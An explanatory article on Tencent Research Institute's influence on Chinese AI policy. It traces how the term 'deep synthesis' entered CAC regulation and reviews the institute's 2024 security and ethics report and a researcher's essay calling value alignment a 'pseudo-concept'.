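# Tencent Research Institute in China's AI policy debate and at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference

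## The institute and the people it tries to reach

Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院) is the in-house policy think tank of Tencent, the Chinese technology company that owns WeChat, an app people in China use for messages, payments and much else. Its researchers work on law, public policy, the digital economy and the social effects of technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of their main subjects. They write for the officials who draft China's AI rules, the experts who write technical standards, the Chinese public, and analysts abroad. It is fairly easy to show that officials could have read the institute's work but much harder to show that it changed their decisions, partly because Tencent has money at stake in the rules and has other ways of pressing its case.

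### Its place inside Tencent

Guo Kaitian (Leon Guo), a senior vice president of Tencent, chairs the institute. According to *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, a biography from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he led the institute's formation and has overseen Tencent's public policy, legal affairs and public relations, among other things, since September 2007. The biography does not give the year the institute was formed. Founding dates in other sources may refer to a separate technology laboratory that Tencent opened under the same English name, with more than 100 million yuan in funding and Tencent's chief architect, Zheng Quanzhan, in charge.

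Si Xiao, known in English as Jason Si, is the institute's dean and a Tencent vice president. He has a doctorate in law and worked at the Chinese internet companies NetEase and Xunlei before joining Tencent. According to *Jason Si*, a profile from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), he is responsible for Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. He supervises graduate students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, sits on the council of the China Law Society, and writes for newspapers that officials read, including Study Times, the paper of the Communist Party's central training school. He is also a research fellow at CUHK, so its praise for his "broad academic and industry influence" is weak evidence of that influence. His positions are better evidence, since they place him among the legal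 academics whom Chinese regulators tend to consult.

Si has also held research and policy jobs at Tencent at the same time, both studying policy and representing the company on it. Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* (2019) lists three current titles for him: dean of the institute, general manager of Public Strategy Research, and Director of Public Policy.

In an author note on the bookseller Porchlight Books' page for *Caict*, the institute openly calls itself "a public strategy research unit of Tencent" and presents the company's products and data as a research advantage. The same page describes a law centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. The centre advises departments on legislation.

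### What it publishes, and where

The institute's most substantial products are long reports, often written with outside partners. For a 2021 study of the digital economy in China, the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, it worked with experts from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, and used international input-output tables to measure the size of digital industries. It wrote a 2025 report on large AI models in finance with the accounting firm KPMG and has also covered AI in advertising, according to its *Tech for Good* page. In September 2024 it announced a report on AI and sustainable development under the headline *人机共生新框架*, roughly "a new framework for human–machine symbiosis".

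The institute releases some of this output alongside Tencent's sales effort. In May 2019 it and Tencent Cloud, the company's cloud computing business, released that year's Digital China Index at a summit in Kunming, where officials also heard about Tencent's commercial plans. Tencent hosted the event with the city government and the province's culture and tourism department, and more than 10,000 people attended, according to Huanqiu's *2019腾讯全球数字生态大会在云南召开 生态升级共创数字纪元* (2019).

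A second outlet is the institute's public account on WeChat, which its parent company owns. Organisations use these accounts to publish articles to subscribers within the app. Tencent Research Institute invites readers to follow its account for a weekly newsletter from Tech for Good, a project on the social effects of technology that dates from 2017. Readers also had to send the account a keyword to get a download link for the full text of the 2021 digital economy study.

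Tsinghua University's *2018 清华大学智库大数据报告* (2018) tracked 1,065 Chinese think tanks through 2018 and found official WeChat accounts for 415 of them. Those accounts published 104,000 articles that year and drew 620 million reads, or about 6,000 per article. The report described social media as an indirect route to officials, because WeChat articles with more than 100,000 reads had begun to attract the attention of decision-making departments. But it also found that relatively few articles on other WeChat accounts cited company and private think tanks, which it grouped together, and that those articles did not spread widely. The figures are old and do not measure the institute's own readership, though they suggest that running an active account is far from enough to set the terms of debate.

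The institute's website serves as an archive. Its Chinese menu divides the research into law and policy, digital society, and industrial economy, with separate projects on AI and society, applications of new technology, and future cities. The English section has less material. It includes articles posted in April 2020 on subjects such as competition over data and fairness in AI hiring, and the menu for the institute's English newsletter, the TRI Weekly, lists two issues.

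Si also edits a journal, Internet Frontiers (《互联网前沿》), some of which appears on the website. The journal covers more than policy. One of the articles that Tencent Research Institute has reposted draws lessons for innovators from mushroom-gathering, bamboo and bees.

The institute's staff meet academics, businesspeople and officials at events. On 26 May 2026, the institute and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty held a forum on living with AI, which drew more than 300 guests. The organisers released a report on how AI changes organisations, with case studies that included Tencent's WorkBuddy, according to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026). The largest event is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a government-backed annual conference in Shanghai where Tencent has held its own forum.

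### How the internet regulator drafts a rule

For AI policy, the most important readers work at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that drafted most of the country's early AI rules. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) reconstructed how the CAC wrote its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and its 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", a broad Chinese term for content that people generate or edit with deep learning. Much of the process took place behind closed doors, so Sheehan relied on documents, conversations with advisers who took part, and some inference.

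The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but less in-house knowledge of the technical and legal details of AI. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting at which ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors to explain its algorithms to CAC officials because they understood so little of the detail. Such an agency needs outside help and may seek it well before it starts drafting rules. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) to set up a committee on AI and online content. The AIIA is a body of companies, universities and state institutions that several ministries set up in 2017, and CAICT leads it in practice. The committee held workshops with leading platform companies, drafted pledges and technical requirements, and asked companies for recommendations.

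The drafting itself then went roughly as follows, though Sheehan cautions that the CAC does not handle every rule in the same way.

1. One CAC bureau takes the lead. The agency has more than a dozen, and the choice affects who gets a hearing, because a bureau chief may rely on experts he or she already knows. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted both the recommendation and the deep synthesis rules.
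2. The bureau consults academics, think tanks and industry, through informal conversations, workshops and commissioned reports. More than a hundred experts may contribute to a single rule. Some only offer comments, while others draft parts of the text. The CAC sometimes forms an official drafting group, whose membership it does not always publish.
3. The draft goes to the other CAC bureaus for comment, and then to other ministries and agencies.
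4. The CAC publishes a draft and invites comments from experts, companies and ordinary citizens.
5. Officials revise the text and send it round the relevant ministries once more.
6. The CAC issues the final version, often with other ministries as co-signatories. It published the draft recommendation rules alone on 27 August 2021. When it signed the final text on 31 December, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator signed too.

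A company's researchers have their best chance to influence the text during the expert consultation, while the wording is still open. They can comment again on the public draft, like anyone else, but by then several parts of the government have already reviewed it. They can also publish before a lead bureau starts work and hope that the experts it later consults will have picked up their terms and arguments. This is slower and less certain, but it doesn't require an invitation.

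Companies have no formal place in the rounds among ministries, where the changes can be large. The final recommendation rules included a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition that was not in the draft. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which enforces competition law, probably asked for the ban when it became a signatory. The CAC also hears from outsiders other than companies. Advisers on the same rules told Sheehan that a magazine investigation into the treatment of food-delivery riders, and the public anger that followed, led to the provisions protecting workers whose schedules are set by algorithms.

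Technical standards give companies another chance to influence regulation after a rule takes effect. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, turns general duties into tests that a product can pass or fail. Its October 2023 draft for generative AI, for example, would have required each training dataset to contain less than 4 percent objectionable content. Such details determine much of the cost of compliance, so companies have good reason to want a say in them.

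### Research, lobbying and whose name is on the page

Tencent also has government relations staff, who can put the company's case to officials in private. They may have the same aim as the institute, but their meetings usually leave nothing for outsiders to examine. Anyone can compare the wording of a published report with a later rule, though a match alone cannot show whether the report or private lobbying influenced officials. When the CAC adopted the term "deep synthesis", which the institute had promoted in a 2020 report, Sheehan could not establish whether officials had picked it up from public debate or whether Tencent's lobbyists had pressed for it directly.

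Tencent publishes its own responsible AI principles, one of which commits it to contribute to technical standards. This is a company commitment, not evidence that the institute's researchers have done anything on a standards committee. Articles signed by individual researchers differ from both company statements and institute reports. *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践* (Si, 2024), published in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, surveys trends in large AI models with Tencent's Hunyuan model as the main example, and credits the company with breakthroughs. Si gave the institute as his affiliation. The article is one executive's account of his employer's technology, but a reader could easily mistake it for independent scholarship or an institute report.

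The categories blur in practice. At WAIC in July 2020, Si, the institute's dean, launched Tencent's first comprehensive white paper on AI, and the institute put his speech on its website. In the speech, Si (2020) praised government support for the industry, described Tencent's products at length, and called for laws and ethical norms to keep AI controllable and reliable. The label on a report can also mislead. In January 2022 the institute's site announced a long study of explainable AI, the effort to show why a system produced a given result, under the headline *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (Tencent Research Institute, 2022). The headline begins "Tencent releases" and does not mention the institute.

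The institute therefore has two roles that are hard to separate. It produces research that officials, academics and journalists can use, and it belongs to a company whose streaming services, film studio and games all stand to gain from AI-generated content and to lose from strict rules on it. Sheehan found much of the institute's work, including its 2020 report, well researched and technically sophisticated. He thought "deep synthesis" was a fairer name than "deepfake" for AI-generated content in general, but he also noted that the report's conclusions were convenient for Tencent.

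## How "deep synthesis" entered Chinese regulation

Chinese officials first took an interest in AI-generated media because people were swapping faces in videos. The press called the results 深度伪造, a translation of "deepfake" that means "deep forgery". In January 2022 the CAC published draft rules under a milder and much broader name, 深度合成, or "deep synthesis", which also covers AI-written text, generated music and virtual scenery. Tencent Research Institute had proposed that name in May 2020. The timing supports the institute's claim to influence but does not show how the name reached the rules' drafters.

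### Face swaps and the first rules

In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro (换脸哥) posted a clip from the 1994 television series Legend of the Condor Heroes in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another actress, Yang Mi. The clip spread at once and started arguments about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He took it down within two days and apologised. In April a subcommittee of the legislature, which was then drafting a new civil code, announced a ban on using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. The subcommittee said that "some ministries" had raised the issue of deepfakes, according to Sheehan, and it specifically mentioned face-swapping.

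The Zao app, which let anyone swap faces, followed in August 2019 and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Users and journalists complained about privacy and misinformation, and the CAC's deputy director had to answer questions about regulating it. *Huanlian, or changing faces* (2021), a journal article on face-swapping in China, takes its title from the everyday Chinese word for what Zao did (换脸), which was neutral enough but applied only to faces.

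In November 2019 the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued rules on online audio and video. The rules banned the use of deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with the technology. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao. It was unclear which applications they covered and how the labels should work.

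The AIIA's committee on online content was also working for the CAC. In January 2020 it began collecting examples of deepfake technology and recommendations from companies, and developing tests for detection tools. Companies therefore had at least one way to give their views to the regulator's advisers before the institute published its report.

### The institute's report and Tencent's white paper

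The institute published its report in the first half of 2020, while the pandemic was slowing regulatory work on these subjects. Its title translates as *AI-Generated Content Development Report 2020: Deep Synthesis's First Year of Commercialization*. The institute argued that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" label for all AI-generated content and unfairly stigmatized the technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, which kept the first half of the Chinese word for "deepfake" and replaced "forgery" with "synthesis". "Generative AI" was not yet a common term in policy debate, so there was room for a new one.

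Much of the report dealt with uses of the technology in entertainment, education, health care and other industries. The institute predicted that commercial applications could take off in 2020. The report also covered fraud, misinformation and election interference, and traced the word "deepfake" to Reddit, where a user had put female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. A long section covered American and European bills against deepfakes as well as China's rules. The institute accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but it argued that deep synthesis "won't erode truth in society" and advised governments not to rush, and to take a tolerant and prudent approach that left useful applications alone.

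The institute was asking regulators for a new name and for restraint. A regulator could easily grant the first without the second.

Tencent Research Institute kept promoting the term "deep synthesis". Sheehan links to a copy of the report on the news portal Sina dated 25 May 2020, three days before the legislature adopted the Civil Code. On 13 July, the institute posted an article claiming in its headline that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the code for the first time. The code does not use that term. The institute had applied its own term to the clause on likeness rights, which forbids forgery using information technology and which legislators wrote with face-swapping in mind.

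Tencent's AI white paper (*腾讯人工智能白皮书*), which Si launched at WAIC on 10 July 2020, is easy to confuse with the May report because it also promotes deep synthesis, but its authorship is less clear. Tencent (2020) presented the paper as part of the company's own AI plans, alongside four new platforms for uses such as entertainment and content review, and did not mention the institute. However, Si signed the preface as the institute's dean, which links the institute to the paper but doesn't show who wrote the chapters.

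The white paper has a section on the "new momentum" deep synthesis could bring to digital content. Among its main findings are that entertainment and digital content are the technology's main market and that there is demand for virtual humans. In its final chapter, the white paper recommends that legislators and regulators consider international competition and the technology's economic and social value, and that they allow early trials. The institute had given similar advice in May, but the white paper also served to promote Tencent's AI business.

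Jeffrey Ding and Caroline Meinhardt, who both study China, translated the white paper into English. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* drew on their translation and highlighted Tencent's request that regulators "be prudent". *Deepfakes for Good*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took examples from the paper, including digital doubles of dead actors, virtual fitting rooms for online shoppers, and synthetic voices for people who can no longer speak. The examples also included Zao, presented as a legitimate use less than a year after the public backlash against it. Both titles used "deepfakes", the word the institute wanted to retire, and the summary referred to "deepfake synthesis", so Tencent's argument reached readers abroad mostly without its new vocabulary. This coverage shows foreign interest in Tencent's views but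 has little bearing on what the CAC read.

### From the Party's "deepfakes" to the CAC's "deep synthesis"

Seven months after the institute's report, the Party leadership was still using the older term, "deepfakes". In December 2020 the Central Committee issued an outline for legal reform up to 2025 that listed deepfakes and recommendation algorithms among many matters needing legislation or regulation. Sheehan treats their inclusion as a success for the CAC, which had spent several years establishing itself as the regulator for both.

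The CAC's draft of 28 January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in its title and did not contain the word "deepfake". However, an article published with it explained that the draft answered the Central Committee's call to deal with deepfakes. The drafters evidently knew that their instruction was about deepfakes and chose a different term at some point in the thirteen months between that call and the draft.

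DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, published the draft in English within a week as *Translation* (2022). The CAC adopted the final rules on 3 November 2022 and signed them on 25 November as Order No. 12, with the agreement of the industry and police ministries. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

The rules define deep synthesis technology as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative or synthetic algorithms to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. Six groups of examples follow:

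- text, including question-and-answer dialogue
- speech, including text-to-speech and voice conversion
- other sound, such as music
- faces and other biometric features in images and video, including face swaps
- other image and video content, including image enhancement
- digital characters and virtual scenes

The list is not exhaustive. Face-swapping, which had started the whole process, is now one example within one group.

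Companies that offer deep synthesis services must keep to the "correct political direction" and not produce or spread fake news. They must review users' prompts and the output, automatically or by hand. If a tool edits a person's face, voice or other biometric features, the provider must remind the user to get that person's consent. Such tools need a security assessment, as do tools whose output might involve national security or the "nation's image".

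All generated or edited content must carry a digital mark that identifies it. Content that could confuse or mislead the public also needs a conspicuous label. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the CAC's algorithm registry, which the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms created. The 2022 rules extended filing and security assessments to companies that supply the underlying technology to other providers.

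These far-reaching duties are hard to reconcile with the tolerant approach that the institute had recommended. The pandemic and the CAC's long consultations could explain the twenty months between its report and the draft, even if the institute had no influence on the timing.

### Testing the claim of influence

Sheehan's main evidence is that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the institute's report. The term became somewhat more common in policy debate over the next eighteen months, and then the CAC put it in the title of a regulation. An unusual phrase is easier to trace than a general idea such as "regulate prudently", which many people may reach on their own. Tencent also had an obvious reason to promote the term.

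A search of state media would miss earlier uses in technical papers, company documents or the private work of expert committees. "Synthesis" was already an ordinary technical word in Chinese, as in "speech synthesis", so someone else could have combined it with "deep". The institute was the first prominent user of the term that Sheehan found, but it may not have invented the term.

The CAC had also used some of the vocabulary already. In *虚拟数字人系列之六*, a guide to the draft for companies that make virtual humans, Duan Zhichao, Xu Yuanjing and Wang Yuanjiao (2022), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, noted that earlier rules had covered synthesis algorithms, or content made with "deep learning, virtual reality" and other new technologies, in general terms. Two of those sets of rules date from 2019, before the institute's report. The 2022 definition also pairs deep learning with virtual reality,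 so it probably owes something to the CAC's own earlier drafting. The main evidence linking it to the institute is the name "deep synthesis".

Nobody outside the process has shown whether the term "deep synthesis" got into the draft through Tencent's lobbying or through public debate. In his detailed account, Sheehan calls its route into the draft "a mystery". His evidence supports that better than the claim in his summary, where he credits Chinese technology companies with "successfully nudging regulators" away from "deepfakes". The institute probably helped to make the term available, but it is not known whether the institute or anyone else at Tencent persuaded the CAC to use it.

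If the institute did succeed, the result may have been worse for Tencent. Before 2020, regulators had concentrated on deepfakes, usually face swaps. To show how useful the technology could be, the institute grouped face swaps with many other kinds of AI-generated media, and the CAC then regulated the whole group. Rules that cover virtual scenes and image enhancement affect much more of Tencent's business than rules on face swaps would have. Sheehan suggests that the report may have contributed to a broader but somewhat less severe regulation. He adds that regulators may have planned to write broad rules anyway, and the general wording of the 2019 rules gives this some support.

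Later events make the possible disadvantage to Tencent look smaller. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rules, which already covered chatbots because they applied to text generation. Regulators still issued separate rules for generative AI in July 2023, so a narrow regulation on deepfakes would have spared Tencent's text generators for only several months. It could have spared products such as image enhancement for longer.

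### Standards, and what became of the term

The deep synthesis rules required companies to mark their content but left many details to technical standards. A 2023 standard clarified the marking requirements. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Providers must add visible or audible labels, as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata that identify the content as AI-generated and record the service provider. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and alert users. Tencent has both sets of duties because it develops generative models and runs WeChat.

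A second standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary and sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, covering training data, models and the safeguards around them. It grew out of earlier work by TC260, whose October 2023 draft required a model to give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of prompts on sensitive topics such as ideology, politics, race and gender. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse to answer, so a company could not pass simply by making its chatbot avoid politics.

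Sheehan does not say that Tencent or the institute took part in standards work. He does not name the platform companies that attended the AIIA committee's workshops, and his study predates both 2025 standards, so it cannot show who worked on them. Voluntary national standards in China normally list the organisations and individuals who drafted them. If a Tencent company were listed, that would be good evidence that Tencent took part, but there would be no good reason to credit the institute with any part of either standard unless one of the named drafters worked there.

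Chinese regulators kept using the term "deep synthesis" after "generative AI" arrived. The 2023 generative AI rules did not replace the deep synthesis rules, and Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a law firm's guide, lists the two side by side. Providers of generative AI must also meet the existing deep synthesis duties. In June 2023 the CAC published its first list of registered deep synthesis algorithms, which made the term a category that companies encounter when they file their products. The 2025 labelling measures mostly use the term "AI-generated synthetic content", but they cite particular articles of the deep synthesis rules to specify which content needs a label.

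"Deepfake" is also still in use. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun used it in the title of *CAC Issues Landmark Rule to Rein in Deepfake Misuse*, which described the 2022 regulation to English readers. In September 2026 a think tank of the state news agency Xinhua published an article by two Fudan University researchers on the risks of AI forgeries. The English summary in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026) calls these forgeries deepfakes throughout. The institute had objected to using the word for all AI-generated content, while the researchers were using it for harmful fakes.

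## Value alignment: reports, WeChat essays and readers abroad

Value alignment (价值对齐) means making an AI system act in accordance with human values and intentions. The idea came to China from English-language research, and Chinese experts were already discussing it when the institute and its partners published a long report on AI security and ethics in January 2024. The term's use in a later policy paper is therefore not particular evidence of the institute's influence, though the use of "deep synthesis" might be. The institute's writing on alignment is better evidence of how its work reaches readers abroad. The 2024 report has reached them, and so has a 2026 essay in which one of the institute's researchers rejects the whole idea of alignment.

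### The 2024 report

The institute wrote the Large Model Security and Ethics Research Report 2024 (大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024) with a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University and two Tencent teams, according to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, who also worked on the translation of Tencent's 2020 white paper, translates Chinese writing on AI. The Tencent teams were Hunyuan, which builds the company's large language models, and Zhuque, which works on security. Three of the five co-authors therefore belonged to Tencent, and one of them, Hunyuan, made the kind of product the report was about.

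Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, summarised the report in English on 30 January. Much of it treated a large model as software that attackers might steal or break. It advised developers to protect the source code, development environment and servers before launch, and afterwards to also secure whatever outsiders can reach, such as web pages, apps and mini-programs. Other parts dealt with privacy leaks and hostile inputs, and recommended better safety evaluations and more transparent models.

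On value alignment, the report set the goal of matching an AI system's behaviour to human values, preferences, ethical principles and intentions. It described four kinds of method:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the answers they prefer
- scalable oversight, in which people get help, often from other AI systems, to check work that they could not reliably check alone
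- changes to the training data, such as removing harmful material
- explainable AI, on which the institute had announced a study in 2022

These were the standard methods of the time, and most were foreign. The report also highlighted a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in applications built on large language models, compiled by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an international software security group.

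Chinese interest in alignment was already growing. On 21 January, shortly before the report came out, a working group of the AIIA and an office of CAICT held a seminar on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Speakers discussed recent alignment research, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. That May, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models, up from about six in the preceding period, with alignment the most popular subject. Unofficial expert drafts of a national AI law already included provisions on aligning the values of AGI.

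A later CAICT report shows why shared vocabulary is weak evidence of the institute's influence. Written by four people with ties to CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the police ministry, it lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. It also cites the OWASP list, which Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the institute had highlighted too. He took this as a sign that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign work closely. It doesn't show that CAICT learned from the institute, since both could have read OWASP directly.

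In July 2024, Tencent's *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024), a report on ten trends in large models, called human–machine alignment an important competitive strength for AI products. Si, the institute's dean, sat on the report's editorial board with Tencent Cloud executives and a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

### Wang Huanchao's "pseudo-concept"

Two years later Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the institute, argued that value alignment is a "pseudo-concept" and that its defenders should admit it has failed. Wang had defended the concept in an article about two years earlier and argued for looking at it from a developmental perspective.

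Zilan Qian, who writes in English about AI in China, published a machine translation of the essay and added footnotes. The translation is undated, but Wang must have finished the essay in February 2026 or later, because he cites a paper from that month and says that seven years have passed since an article he wrote in 2019. A link in the comments leads to the Chinese original on WeChat but does not identify the public account, so it is not clear whether the institute published the essay itself. The byline gives Wang's job at the institute, but that does not make the essay the institute's position or Tencent's.

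Wang begins with OpenAI, which set up a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 to work out how to align AI much more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power over four years, but disbanded it after ten months. Wang takes this as a sign that the concept may be unsound. But he also quotes Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, who complained on leaving that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. This suggests that the team may have ended because OpenAI neglected its work, which would not show that the concept is unsound.

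He also attributes several statistics to researchers at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere, without giving any study's title or authors. His arguments therefore can't rely on these statistics, and they mostly don't need to, since two of the three are philosophical.

The first is that nobody can define values well enough to copy them into a machine. Wang draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in 1958 that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and have no common measure. John Rawls later proposed that people could still agree on principles of justice if none of them knew what position they would hold in society. Wang replies that a few executives and contractors choose an AI system's values, and they do not represent the public. In his view, RLHF reduces difficult moral judgements to scores, while Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model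 on written principles, reduces them to a list of rules.

Berlin's argument is a good reason to doubt that any single ranking of values is correct, but people who rank values differently can still agree on some things. Someone who puts liberty first and someone who puts equality first can both want a chatbot to refuse to help make a chemical weapon. Chinese laboratories already test models for dangers of this kind. The 2024 report's definition of alignment also included human intentions. Getting a system to do what its user meant is a hard technical problem, but it doesn't require agreement on a theory of justice.

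Some alignment researchers accept Berlin's point and still pursue alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Ou, 2026) summarises an article arguing that alignment should not mean making AI maximise human preferences, partly because some values cannot be compared on one scale. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin also treats disagreement between groups as part of the problem. His *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* argues that an aligned system should preserve preconceptions that reflect cultural diversity and filter out harmful bias, which he defines as a preconception that persists despite clear counterexamples. He thinks large language models such as DeepSeek's cannot do this, but he keeps the goal of alignment and proposes a different kind of AI to reach it.

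Wang's second argument is that a few private companies on the American West Coast choose values for AI in humanity's name, although humanity has elected no one to speak for it. He calls this "value ghostwriting". When a company writes that its model should be fair, it has to choose, knowingly or not, between fair procedures and fair outcomes, or between the individual and the group.

People working on alignment discuss this more often than Wang claims. In early 2024 Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment laboratory at Peking University, told the Chinese magazine Lifeweek that there is no single standard for human values and that countries understand the term differently. Microsoft's *Value Compass* research project studies how to align AI with values that vary between cultures and change over time. *Value Compass Leaderboard* (Yi, 2025) describes a platform for evaluating models against the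 values of particular cultures. Wang's complaint about who decides still applies, though, because researchers can measure a culture's values without giving anyone in that culture a say.

It also applies to China, which he leaves out. He criticises only American AI companies, although his own employer trains large models and has to decide how they should behave. The Chinese state makes some of those decisions through political requirements like those in the deep synthesis rules. His account of ghostwriting therefore omits the companies and officials who choose the values of the AI that most people in China use.

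The third argument is that people and AI systems influence each other. Developers try to teach a system human values while its users absorb its style and judgements, and one system can talk to hundreds of millions of people at once. Wang therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat values as something people already have and a machine merely receives.

Other Chinese scholars have made similar arguments. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call the process "reverse value alignment" and describe three stages: deception about values, a surrender of human sovereignty, and "reverse colonisation". They want people to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and recognition. Wang Huanchao, who does not go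 that far, describes AI as a statistical apparatus without consciousness.

If people do pick up values from AI, the people who score a model's answers may already have learned their standards from earlier models, which is a real difficulty for developers. But it is an odd reason to give up on alignment, because the more a system shapes its users, the more it matters which values its developers have given it.

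### "Alignment theatre" and the replies

Wang rejects alignment as a way to make AI safe and argues that it survives because it has other uses. He calls it "alignment theatre", after the security expert Bruce Schneier's term "security theatre" for airport checks that make passengers feel safer without stopping terrorists. He says alignment reassures the public and regulators, gives investors a story about compliance, and gives safety-minded employees a reason not to leave for a competitor.

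A company may well benefit in all these ways from work that also reduces risk. To show that alignment is only theatre, Wang would need evidence that it does not make models safer, and he offers very little. He argues that alignment training makes models less capable, but that does not show that the training fails to make them safer. His claim also seems to conflict with Tencent's 2024 description of alignment as a competitive strength, though both could be true if customers prefer a slightly weaker model that behaves well.

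Qian, who does not work on alignment and did not claim to judge the technical criticism, strongly agreed that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment is not one-way. But Qian found the charge of theatre too harsh and thought alignment researchers were doing important work, even if value alignment occupied a moral high ground that was "probably too high". Qian suggested that the worry about cost might be particularly Chinese, because Chinese laboratories have less money and computing power to spare than American ones. Qian also observed that Chinese commentators often interpret safety commitments as a way to make money, though people elsewhere do so too.

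Wang wants to replace alignment with public deliberation, in which the people affected keep working out what they want from AI. He proposes four changes:

1. Public debate should drop dramatic terms such as "superintelligence" and deal with problems that people can observe now.
2. Any document that claims to represent human values should disclose who drafted it, who took part and how they settled conflicts.
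3. Sociologists, educators, anthropologists and clinical psychologists should lead research into how AI changes people.
4. Companies should disclose how much money and computing power they spend on alignment, in terms comparable with their spending on products.

The second and fourth are practical, and a supporter of alignment could adopt both. The fourth would provide some of the evidence that the charge of theatre lacks. Qian liked the idea of dropping vague terms but doubted that governments could deal only with harms that had already appeared, because policy takes time and AI moves fast.

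More fundamentally, deliberation can only settle what people want. Someone must then train a model to behave that way and check that it does, which is most of what alignment researchers do. Wang's proposal also seems to require everyone affected by AI to take part, which is impossible, so someone would have to represent the rest. In a separate published response to the essay, one reader wrote that Wang had identified "some legitimate frustrations" but had no better solution. Another accepted the political diagnosis and wanted to use computer hardware to enforce limits on AI, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

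### What analysts abroad take from the institute

ChinAI has given the institute more attention than either Concordia AI or DigiChina, the Stanford translation project, has. It devoted two successive issues to the 2024 report. The second was headlined *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment* (Ding, 2024), although the report dealt at length with ordinary software security. About two years later, Ding mentioned the report again in his issue on CAICT, as another example of Chinese experts using the OWASP list. In each case he used the institute to show what people in China were reading and thinking, and did not credit it with shaping any rule.

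The institute has a much smaller place in Concordia AI's work. The February 2024 issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, included the institute only through a reading-list link to ChinAI, so the two newsletters do not show independent interest in the report. When *The State of AI Safety in China* covered technical work, it named other parts of Tencent. It credited researchers at WeChat AI and Peking University with a study of hidden "backdoor" attacks on AI agents, and listed Tencent among the companies that wrote or reviewed two international standards on AI security. The headlines of *AI Safety in China* from May to October 2026 are about regulators, diplomacy, model releases and risk tests, and none names the institute.

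DigiChina's front page covers subjects including data transfer rules, the personal information law, Chinese open-weight models and a Politburo study session on AI, but it does not mention the institute. All three outlets mention the institute only rarely, and the fullest English account of its influence is still Sheehan's, which concerns deep synthesis.

Few Chinese documents reach English readers. Ding (2019) wrote in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that Chinese outlets translate major Western writing on AI within a day or two, while English speakers know much less about the Chinese debate. A handful of translators therefore strongly influence which Chinese voices seem important.

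Ding lets readers choose some of the articles he translates. He explained in *ChinAI Newsletter* in November 2023 that he looks through WeChat, gives short previews of ten recent articles, and asks readers to vote on which he should translate. Readers were still voting in 2026, with extra weight for paying subscribers, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. To Ding's amusement, they often pick the most technical option, which favours organisations that write long reports. The vote reflects what interests subscribers to an English-language newsletter, which may differ from what interests officials in Beijing.

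A translator can also make Tencent look more or less impressive. In his 2019 article, Ding drew on an essay by Li Guofei, a well-known writer among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li reported that departments kept their customer data from one another and that few engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. A foreign reader who knew only the institute's reports, or Tencent's white paper, would have had a more favorable view of the company.

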